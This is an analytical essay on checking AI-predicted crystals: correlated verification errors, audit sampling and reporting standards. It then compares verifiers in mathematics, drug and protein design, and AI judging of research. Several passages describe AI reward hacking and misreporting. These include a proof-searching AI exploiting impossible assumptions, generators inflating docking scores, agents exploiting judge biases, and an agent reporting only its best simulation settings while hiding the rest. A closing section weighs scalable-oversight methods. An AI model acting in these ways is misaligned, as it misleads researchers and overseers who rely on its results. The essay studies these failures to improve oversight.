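An extra check is useful only if it can catch errors that the earlier checks miss. Refitting the same X-ray pattern with the same candidate phases, for example, will probably repeat the original mistake. The table lists the main checks in the order a predicted crystal would usually undergo them.

| Check | Cost per candidate | Typical error | What it shares with the check before |
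|---|---|---|---|
| Learned potential | Seconds to minutes of computing | About 0.02 eV/atom from DFT for the best models, more on unfamiliar structures | Often the generator's training data |
| DFT with PBE | Roughly 100 CPU hours, or $1 | About 0.035 eV/atom from experiment when compounds compete only with compounds | The functional behind the potential's training data, and the hull's list of phases |
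| Second functional (r2SCAN) | About five times as much as PBE | About the same as PBE in that comparison | The list of phases, the ordered cell and usually the software |
| Disorder test | Almost nothing for a classifier, far more for a simulation of many arrangements | A classifier is wrong for about 10% of known compounds | Very little, if it uses only the composition |
| Expert reading | Minutes to hours of a specialist's time | Nobody has measured it | Knowledge of the same published crystals |
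| Synthesis | About 7 hours in the A-Lab | A failed recipe does not rule a compound out | Little, apart from the literature behind the recipes |
| Independent characterisation | Days to months | Depends on the method | The sample, and any weakness of a method used twice |

The times for expert reading and characterisation are rough guesses, and the computing figures come from other kinds of search, so all of these numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude. In *Systematic global structure search of bismuth-based binary systems under pressure* (2025), relaxing 260 random structures with DFT took 140,000 CPU hours, or about 540 each. A learned potential would have needed an estimated 0.27 hours for all 260. When DFT started from structures that the potential had already relaxed, it took roughly 100 hours each. *An automated framework for exploring and learning potential-energy surfaces*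 (2024) gives a price of about $100 for 10,000 core hours. *FastCSP* (2025) reports that relaxing a molecular crystal with UMA takes two to three minutes on one graphics processor.

GNoME's substitutions produced more than a billion candidates, so checking them all at a dollar per crystal would cost more than a billion dollars. DFT already takes up to 45% of the core hours on Archer2, a British national supercomputer, according to the Matbench Discovery paper.

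The last column of the table matters most. Switching to a second functional changes one term in the energy and almost nothing else. In *MP-ALOE* (2025), each r2SCAN calculation even starts from the electron wavefunctions of a PBE run in the same program. This overlap is fine when the question is only about energy. Zhang and colleagues compared their new structure for GdNiSn₄ with the older, more symmetrical one using two functionals and several treatments of magnetism, and the new structure had the lower energy every time. But switching functionals does not add competing phases that are missing from the hull.

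### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate crystals, of which 200 (2%) are truly stable. A check passes 90% of the stable candidates and 10% of the unstable ones. It accepts 180 stable crystals and 980 unstable ones, so only 15.5% of the crystals that pass are stable.

A second check with the same error rates, and errors independent of the first check's, would leave 162 stable crystals and 98 unstable ones. The stable share rises to 62%. If the two checks tend to make the same mistakes, the second removes far fewer unstable crystals. When each check passes a given kind of crystal with probability p, the chance that both pass it is

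p² + ρ p(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between the two results for crystals of that kind. With ρ = 0.8, an unstable crystal passes both checks with probability 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.082, and a stable one with probability 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.882. That leaves about 176 stable crystals and 804 unstable ones, and the stable share is 18%.

| Correlation between the checks | Stable share after both |
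|---|---|
| 0 | 62% |
| 0.2 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 18% |
| 1 | 15.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes about half the benefit of the second check. Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help either. If all the checks return one shared verdict with probability 0.8, and their results are otherwise independent, five checks still give a stable share of about 18%.

The 10% false-positive rate is a round number. *A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (2020) reported rates of 25–38% for models that used only a compound's formula, while eSEN-30M-OAM has a rate of 1.3% on Matbench Discovery. These rates exclude any error that the models share with DFT.

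Prakash and colleagues ran DFT on 21 generated crystals whose hulls had fewer than 12 reference phases. The DFT and UMA results on metastability matched for 19 of them. But both hulls were missing the same competing phases, so the two checks were almost completely correlated, and their agreement is very little evidence that the crystals are metastable.

### Ensembles trained on the same data

Researchers often run several learned potentials and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Mehdi, Cho and Isayev, 2026) tested this on 3.76 million molecules, using four versions of the AIMNet2 potential trained on the same data. The rank correlation between the versions' disagreement and the actual error was only 0.229. Labelling the half of the predictions with the most disagreement unreliable and the rest reliable was right for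 57.6% of molecules, while labelling every prediction reliable would have been right for 60%.

That comparison is slightly unfair to the ensemble, since the rule had to flag half the molecules when only 40% of the predictions were unreliable. But the signal is weak either way. Mehdi and colleagues say this is because models trained on the same data make the same mistakes wherever the data are sparse.

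Potentials with different designs can have this problem too. *UniFFBench* (2025) compared universal potentials with experimental measurements, and all of them did well on bonds to oxygen. Errors were mostly larger for pairs of elements that are rare in the MPtrj training set. Agreement between potentials is therefore the weakest evidence for unusual combinations of elements, which searches for new compounds tend to explore. Disagreement is still useful, and *Reliability of AI/ML Computational Searches for Magnetic Materials* (2026) recommends using it to flag chemistry that the training data cover poorly.

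Every member of an ensemble can also match DFT closely and be wrong because DFT is wrong. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, trained potentials on five versions of DFT, including PBE, PBE+U and r2SCAN. They combine the five energies as

E = Σ wᵢ Eᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

and fit a range of plausible weights to measured properties of molecules and simple solids. The spread of the resulting predictions then estimates the error relative to experiment. This is a real improvement, because the members differ in something that matters. The formula also shows its limit. If all five energies contain the same error, every combination whose weights add up to one contains it as well, and the spread stays narrow.

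### Rules for the search

Researchers should keep at least one check out of the generator's reward, so that the generator has no chance to learn that check's errors. Prakash and colleagues kept DFT out of the reward, which is why DFT's agreement with UMA on well-referenced hulls counts as evidence. The drawback is that the search cannot learn from the better calculation. A reserved check also becomes weaker evidence each time researchers revise the reward to fix a problem it exposed, because they are then optimising against it by hand.

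The program should abstain when the reference data are too sparse to support a verdict. Mehdi and colleagues measured how abstaining affects accuracy and coverage, using a small classifier that predicts whether a potential's error is below a set limit. The classifier was right for 71.6% of molecules when it had to answer for all of them. When it answered only with at least 90% confidence, it was right for 93.2% of the molecules it answered for, but these were fewer than a quarter of the total.

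Abstaining during training can also make a generator drift towards crystals that go unjudged, as Prakash and colleagues' generator did. They tried giving every crystal on a sparse hull the minimum reward instead. By the benchmark's count, about 32% of the resulting generator's output was metastable, unique and novel on well-referenced hulls, compared with 35% for their final design. The harsher rule did only slightly worse on this measure, but it trains a generator to avoid the least explored chemistry. Prakash and colleagues suggest computing the missing competitors for a promising crystal on a sparse hull.

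Implausibly good scores should be penalised too, but the cutoff that Prakash and colleagues use, 0.1 eV/atom below the hull, would have caught some real compounds, including the six purest products that Gautier's group made. A sensible compromise is to penalise the generator but keep the crystal for a DFT calculation, because the penalty is meant to shape training and the crystal may still be worth the dollar that the calculation costs.

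Researchers should fix the definition of "new" before they search, because a definition chosen afterwards can decide the result, as it did for the 43 A-Lab structures. The definition needs to specify a dated reference database, the matching tolerances and a rule for ordered versions of disordered compounds. *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (2025) gives a strict definition that excludes any crystal matching a structure type in the AFLOW encyclopedia. *LeMat-GenBench* uses the same reference list for every generator, for both novelty and the convex hull.

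A novelty search needs little computing power; Zhang and colleagues searched the ICSD and the Materials Project on an ordinary desktop computer. The more serious problem is that a fixed definition of novelty inherits the database's mistakes, including the wrong structure for LuNiSn₄ that they corrected. Experts therefore need a way to overrule the automatic result, with a written reason.

In the laboratory, the corresponding rule is to check whether known phases explain the diffraction pattern before considering a new one. This guards against looking only for confirmation, which Leeman and colleagues criticised in the A-Lab's work. The rule requires more analysis and makes discoveries harder to establish, because a mixture of enough known phases can sometimes fit a pattern that comes from a new phase. Measuring composition separately can help to distinguish the mixture from the new phase.

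Finally, researchers should report results by strength of evidence. The only drawback is a less impressive headline. Prakash and colleagues split every mSUN rate by the number of reference phases and describe the hits on sparse hulls as "candidates rather than discoveries". They point out that benchmarks already compute the reference-phase counts and could publish them.

### Sampling for an expert audit

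Experts can read only a small part of a long list, so what an audit can prove depends on how they choose the entries. In a simple random sample, every entry has the same chance of selection. If a fraction p of the list is sound, the sample size needed to estimate p to within ±m, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / m²

The worst case is p = 0.5, which requires 97 entries for ±10 percentage points, 385 for ±5 and 1,068 for ±3. The required sample hardly depends on the length of the list, so 385 entries would be enough for all of GNoME. Checking them at an hour each would take one chemist about ten weeks. With only ten random entries, as in Cheetham and Seshadri's audit, the same formula gives ±31 points.

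For a stratified sample, the auditors first divide the list into groups and then sample each group at random. The overall estimate is

p = Σ W_h p_h

where W_h is group h's share of the list and p_h is the sound fraction of the entries sampled from it. Suppose a disorder classifier flags 80% of a list, and 10% of the flagged entries and 60% of the others are sound. The overall rate is 20%. A simple random sample of 400 would estimate this to within ±3.9 points, and a stratified sample of 320 flagged and 80 unflagged entries would manage ±3.4.

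That gain is small for the extra work. Stratifying helps more when the auditors want a separate figure for each group. Sampling 200 entries from each group would narrow the uncertainty for the unflagged group from ±10.7 to ±6.8 points.

Auditors should also oversample the top-ranked candidates, because chemists are likely to try those first and because selection favours the simulator's errors most among them. To estimate the proportion of sound entries in the whole list, auditors then have to weight each group by its share of the list. For example, auditors might read 200 of the top 1,000 entries in a list of 100,000 and 200 of the rest, and find 60 sound entries in the first group and 20 in the second. Pooling the results gives 20%, but the correct estimate for the list is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 10% = 10.2%.

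Prakash and colleagues' DFT checks are a useful example. They drew 90 crystals in three batches and wrote down the sampling plan before running any calculations. Within each group they chose crystals at random, except for some they picked by hand to probe the largest families on sparse hulls. Two calculations failed, and they report both. Their total of 63 agreements out of 67 on well-referenced hulls pools several generators, so it is not a success rate for any one of them. For the final generator the count is 20 out of 22, compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 99%.

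Human audits also need controls. The organisers could hide some real but obscure compounds among the predictions. If the experts reject a fifth of those, they are probably also rejecting about a fifth of the correct predictions.

### Choosing which candidates get expensive checks

An audit estimates how good a list is, while a search tries to find the best candidates for the least money. Random sampling is a poor way to search. Bayesian optimisation fits a probabilistic model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. The multi-fidelity version can also choose between a cheap, approximate test and an expensive, accurate one.

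*Applying Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Chemistry* (Judge, Mroz et al., 2024) identifies two main considerations: the resources the low-fidelity test uses and how well its results correlate with those of the high-fidelity test. *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano et al., 2024) measured the effects of both. In the table, R² measures how well the low-fidelity test predicts the high-fidelity one, and the saving is relative to using the high-fidelity test alone.

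| Problem | Cost of cheap test, relative to expensive | R² | Largest saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covalent organic frameworks (porous crystals) | 0.065 | 0.98 | 68% |
| Energy of dissolving a molecule | 0.1 | 0.88 | 59% |
| Polarisability of molecules | 0.167 | 0.99 | 56% |
| Polarisability, with the cheap test made worse on purpose | 0.5 | 0.49 | 7% with one method, a large loss with another |

In the three successful cases, fewer than 40% of the tests were expensive. Sabanza-Gil and colleagues recommend the approach when the cheap test costs less than about a tenth as much as the expensive one and has an R² above 0.8.

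A learned potential easily meets the cost condition as a guide to DFT. DFT also costs far less than a synthesis, but its energies are a much weaker guide to whether a compound will form. Even a good R² can mislead, because it is computed over the whole pool, while the search selects only the few candidates at the top. The simulator in the earlier worked example has an R² of 0.75 to 0.8, depending on the formula, yet a crystal it placed just below the hull had only a 30% chance of being stable.

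The most demanding checks usually take up most of the computing time. In *Accelerating crystal structure search through active learning with neural networks* (2024), each cycle sent 100 structures to DFT, and these calculations used about 90% of the CPU time. Researchers who use active learning to choose what to check should reserve a few checks for candidates picked at random. The algorithm picks candidates for their promise or their usefulness as training data, so their success rate is a poor guide to the rest of the list.

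### Reporting standards proposed in 2025–2026

Journals already have rules for new compounds. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Experimental details and characterisation required for journal articles* covers new compounds and known compounds made by a new method, and suggests depositing data in a repository. Recent proposals go further, mostly in response to claims made with AI.

*Generative and multimodal AI for materials prediction and design* (2026) calls for a versioned minimum standard for the data behind each reported property. It would cover composition, processing route, microstructure and measurement conditions. Journals could require authors to deposit this information along with their negative results, as structural biologists must deposit atomic coordinates. The paper also proposes that benchmark maintainers publish their reference sets and the criteria they use to compare novelty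 claims.

Other proposals concern the wording of claims. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that each study state whether it reports a design, a synthesised material, a measured property or a confirmed claim. Under this scheme, most of GNoME's crystals are designs. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) rewrites the claim that the A-Lab discovered 43 new materials. The revised claim credits the lab with an automated workflow for proposing, making and characterising target compounds, and makes any claim of discovery depend on corrected identification, novelty checks and independent review.

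Readers need the raw files, however well a claim is worded. Juelsholt, for example, used the refinement file to find the error in the MatterGen experiment. When a claim comes from a search, readers also need to know how many candidates the program scored and which checks supplied the reward to estimate the selection bias.

### What strict checking throws away

Strict checks also discard real materials. If each of the seven checks in the table passed 90% of the real compounds, and their errors were independent, only 48% would survive all seven. The loss would be smaller if the errors were correlated, because the checks would tend to reject the same real compounds. Some of the discarded compounds could be the most interesting candidates, since simulators and experts are both least reliable on unusual chemistry.

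Researchers can avoid most of this loss by publishing the rejected crystals as candidates, with a record of which checks each one passed, failed or did not undergo. A chemist who knows a family of compounds may see that a failure doesn't matter. Cheetham and Seshadri would probably have objected less to a GNoME list labelled this way, since they thought many of its compositions credible. Other failures leave little point in trying to make the material. *Reliability of AI/ML Computational Searches for Magnetic Materials* describes an ordered compound of iron, cobalt and boron that is the most stable arrangement at absolute zero, but becomes disordered at such a low temperature that no heat treatment could produce the order.

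The "unconfirmed" label has to stay with an entry when a database imports it. A candidate with a falsely low energy becomes a competing phase in the hull and can make real compounds look unstable. It may also end up in the training data for the next generator. Databases could limit the damage by letting users build hulls without the unconfirmed entries. Those hulls would have more gaps, so a careful user would compute stability both ways and look closely at any crystal that is stable in one hull but not the other.

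## What carries over to AI research in other fields

In the crystal searches, some computed energies were wrong, and some crystals passed every test without being what chemists wanted. With exact energies, TbSmF₃₀ would probably have dropped off GNoME's list, but the duplicates would have stayed, as would ordered crystals like TbSmSeO₂, whose computed energies may well be correct. Other fields have these two problems in different proportions, depending on what they use as a verifier.

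| Verifier | What acceptance means | What it can miss | How people find its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | That the statement is not the intended one, or does not matter | By reading the statement |
| Simulator or learned predictor | The computed score is good | Errors in the score, and anything the score leaves out | By experiment |
| Human or AI judge | The judge prefers the work or sees no fault in it | Whatever the judge does not know or notice | By asking other judges, or waiting to see whether the work succeeds |

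### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms or from earlier results. Barring a bug in the kernel, an accepted proof is correct, even if an AI system tried a million wrong ones first. A longer search therefore doesn't make the accepted results less reliable, as it does with a simulator.

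The weak point is the formal statement. Lean's natural numbers start at zero and subtraction stops there, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can state a different theorem from the one they meant. They can also assume conditions that nothing satisfies, such as a natural number below zero. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean will correctly accept the proof. An AI system searching for any proof may well find that shortcut, because it is easier than proving the intended theorem.

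Someone who knows the subject has to read a theorem's statement and the definitions behind it. These are usually far shorter than the proof, and they take no longer to read if the proof runs to a million lines. Crystal searches don't allow this shortcut, because a computer can confirm a precise statement such as "This crystal lies on the Materials Project's PBE hull" without settling whether the crystal can exist.

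Mathematicians also disagree about how much a correct proof is worth. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists say AI solutions often appear in a rush, before anyone has isolated the new methods or cited the earlier work.

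This is an example of Goodhart's law, even though the verifier is perfect. Solved problems were a good measure of understanding when people had to understand a problem to solve it, but AI has weakened that link.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects that interpreting an AI system's proofs may take many people, and doesn't think that is necessarily a flaw. The medallists worry partly that nobody will be willing to do this work, which his reply doesn't resolve. Both sides' arguments apply even if the proofs are correct.

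Proof checkers don't check companies' publicity about their AI results either. Michael Harris of Columbia University helped write the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026), he describes a worry that company publicity distorts the purpose of mathematics, which is to expand human understanding. The Next Web reported that the declaration warns of a strong commercial incentive to overstate what AI products can do. The publicity about GNoME's 2.2 million crystals raised a similar problem.

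Outside mathematics, the nearest thing to a proof checker is comparison with a known answer. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that would each typically take a leading expert up to a day. GPT-6-Astra, an OpenAI model, got 98% of the final answers right for an average of under $3 per problem. However, a right answer doesn't guarantee a sound derivation, and new research questions have no known answer to compare against.

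### Docking scores and protein designs

Drug designers have used approximate simulators for decades. A docking program fits a candidate molecule into a pocket on a protein and estimates how strongly it will bind. AutoDock Vina, a widely used one, calculates

score = (sum over contacts between atoms) / (1 + 0.058 N)

where N is the number of bonds in the molecule that can rotate. A more negative score means stronger predicted binding. Most atoms that touch the pocket lower the sum, so a generator that trains on this score can gain by making molecules bigger. Suppose the contacts add up to −10 and the molecule has five rotatable bonds, for a score of −7.8. Attaching a rigid ring that adds −2 to the sum and one rotatable bond improves the score to −8.9.

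A molecule with a better docking score may not bind better in reality, because docking models water and the protein's movement crudely. The score also leaves out solubility, and large, greasy molecules tend to dissolve poorly. Dividing the score by the number of atoms removes the reward for size but favours tiny fragments. Prakash and colleagues had the same problem with their crystal generator, where fixing one loophole in the reward created another.

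Protein design shows how an approximate score can be useful when experiments follow quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that 35 of the 322 tested designs bound (10.9%), with at least one success for every target. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to stick to each target, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test.

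The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a 19% success rate. This is only roughly comparable with OpenAI's rate, because success rates depend on the targets and on what counts as binding. OpenAI's rate also has a statistical uncertainty of about ±3.4 percentage points.

The model did much better on two easier tasks, which started from proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound. Crystal searches have a similar trade-off between success and novelty, because most of Prein and colleagues' successes shared a structure with a known compound.

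On MotifBench, a purely computational test, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. That lead still needs confirming in the laboratory. OpenAI wrote when describing an earlier protein model that computational tests in this field are "often of limited value", because better scores may not mean more useful proteins.

About 89% of the 322 designs tested after passing the computational selection showed no binding. That rate is acceptable for a filter, since 35 working proteins is a useful result, but passing the same selection would be very poor evidence that a design in a published list works. If someone released a million designs selected this way and the same rate held, about 890,000 would not bind. OpenAI's figures are easy to interpret because they include the failures, whereas GNoME's count of 736 experimental matches does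 not.

### People and models as judges

Much research can't be checked by a proof or a quick experiment. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

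Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals they preferred only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers agreed with about 77% of those preferences.

The best model, Fable 5, agreed with 60%. Almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably.

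The mistakes had patterns that a search could exploit. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A research agent trained to score well with such a judge could learn to restate the question instead of improving the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is already very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, but this is a commentator's impression, not a measurement.

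A larger benchmark would reduce the statistical uncertainty. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. But those labels are still opinions, so if reviewers tend to overlook a certain kind of flaw, a model can match their scores perfectly and overlook it too, just as a learned potential can reproduce the errors of DFT.

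Models do much better when experiments supply the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. To reach the same score, the best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for experiments as the best model, Opus 5.5 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

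On TASTE, the related model Opus 5 scored near chance. The tasks are too different to compare directly, since TASTE involves choosing between proposals and the other involves carrying out a project. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can be good at improving a measured result without being good at judging which research is worth doing.

### Agents that run their own simulations

In most of the crystal searches, people chose the simulation settings and wrote the paper. A language-model agent can do both. It can choose the functional, the starting magnetism, the energy corrections and the reference hull, decide when the calculation has worked, and describe the result. This adds a second kind of selection, because the agent can search over settings as well as crystals.

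Suppose a crystal's true energy is 0.02 eV/atom above the hull, and the computed value varies randomly across reasonable settings with a standard deviation of 0.02 eV/atom. The agent tries several independent settings, and the table compares two ways of reporting the results.

| Settings tried | Chance that the lowest result is on or below the hull | Chance that the average is on or below the hull |
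|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82% | Under 0.1% |

With ten settings, the same calculations support opposite conclusions depending on how the agent reports them. The gap would be smaller with real settings, which share some of their errors. But a reader who repeated the reported calculation would get the same answer and might take that as confirmation, because the problem shows only in the runs the agent left out.

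The agent can mislead without intending to. If it treats a disappointing result as a sign of a faulty setup and a good result as a sign of a correct one, it will keep changing settings until the crystal looks stable. People do this too, as the A-Lab's researchers did when they switched to disordered structures after a poor fit. But an agent can try many more alternatives in a day, and if it also writes the paper, colleagues may never see the ones it discarded.

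One defence is to prevent the agent from changing the settings. In Cao's software for crystal searches, an agent can change a crystal in only five ways: replacing, moving, adding or removing an atom, or altering the unit cell. Whoever sets up the search fixes the potential, the relaxation settings and the reference data in advance. The software returns each score with details such as the name of the potential and whether the relaxation finished, so a person can see how it produced the score.

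The agent can still exploit the reward itself. The novelty term in Cao's default reward checks only whether a formula has already appeared in the current run, so table salt would count as new the first time it appeared. Another term favours elements with low atomic numbers, as a rough guide to abundance, so it scores beryllium above iron, which is far more common. Cao describes the reward as a starting point that users should adapt.

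Fixing the settings also has a drawback, because unusual crystals sometimes need unusual settings. A looser rule would let the agent change them but have separate software record every run, including the failures. That software, not the agent, could fill in the number of attempts and the spread of results in the final paper. Somebody else should also repeat the calculation with settings the agent did not choose. These measures won't catch the error if every reasonable setting gives the same wrong answer.

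### Debate, decomposition and critique

AI safety researchers have proposed several methods of scalable oversight, which are ways for people to oversee systems that know more than they do. In an account of its work on automated alignment research, Anthropic notes that discussion of scalable oversight has been largely theoretical. The disputed crystals can serve as test cases for three of the proposed methods.

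In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The judge can know less than the debaters if, as hoped, recognising a flaw is easier than finding it. Each exchange should narrow the disagreement until it depends on a point the judge can check. Debate would work well for TbSmF₃₀, because one debater could point to the fluorine molecules in the structure, and a chemist could count the charges without running a simulation. It would also work well for the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄, because anyone can see whether the diffraction pattern has a peak at 21.1°.

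Decomposition splits a question into parts that are small enough to check, then combines the answers. For a new crystal, the parts might be whether its energy is right, whether the hull is complete, and whether the compound is already known. Each part needs a reliable answer, and the list of parts has to be complete. GNoME's process was already a kind of decomposition, with separate steps for energy, competing phases and duplicates. No step tested whether the elements would share sites at random, so checking each step more carefully would not have caught the disorder.

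In model-assisted critique, an AI system lists possible faults in a piece of work, and a person must be able to tell which are real and which are plausible inventions. An AI critic might have spotted the zeros in the refinement file for MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆ long before Juelsholt did, and any crystallographer could have confirmed them. But the work may still have faults even if the critic finds none.

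All three methods have trouble with an error that every participant's simulator shares. The r2SCAN functional, for example, overestimates iron's magnetism. If both debaters and the judge relied on r2SCAN, they would all accept its value and have nothing to debate. A debater who used the PBE functional would disagree, but the participants could not settle by argument which value was right. Physicists know that PBE's value is closer because they have measured iron's magnetism, and no such measurement exists for a crystal that nobody has made.

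Debate could still show that the evidence is inconclusive. For the A-Lab's Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, one side could show that the known disordered compound also fits the X-ray pattern, so the right verdict would be "undecided". More debaters using the same simulator would help little, for the same reason that correlated checks help little.

The TASTE researchers' discussions give some indirect evidence about whether talking helps when nobody has the right answer. Across all confidence levels, agreement with researchers outside the discussion was 53% beforehand and 49% afterwards, a difference that could be chance. Among strongly confident judgements it rose from 59% to 68%, though this is based on only 65 to 76 comparisons. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, a mistake that discussion can fix. These were cooperative conversations between people, so they are weak evidence about AI systems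 that argue to win.

### How far experiments can correct the record

The optimistic view is that experiments provide the independent check, because a false prediction will eventually fail in the laboratory even if the simulators agree on it. This has already happened with crystals, when the A-Lab's failure to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ exposed an error in DFT that no further calculation with the same functional would have found.

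Automation should make such corrections faster. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) explains that AI has made slower progress in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes an automated laboratory, built with Ginkgo Bioworks, where a model proposes experiments, runs them and uses the results to choose the next ones. The laboratory cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The researchers could measure that cost directly, so a false prediction would show up in the next round of experiments.

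Crystals are harder to test in bulk than proteins. A laboratory can use much the same binding test for hundreds of proteins, but each new crystal needs its own recipe. A failed recipe is also only weak evidence that the crystal can't be made, and researchers can misidentify the product.

Even when an experiment could settle a question, people may have no reason to run it. The wrong structure of LuNiSn₄ went uncorrected from 2000 until Zhang and colleagues grew new crystals for a study published in 2026. Chemists criticised the A-Lab paper within days, but *Nature* did not publish the correction for more than two years. During such delays, errors can spread into databases and training data. Experiments are also unlikely to reveal that a simulator wrongly rejected a real compound.

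Some research cannot yet be checked by experiment. Baig and colleagues point out that work on the risks of misaligned AI often involves forecasts about systems that do not exist yet. If a forecast that a future system will be safe is wrong, the first real test of that forecast may come only when the system exists.
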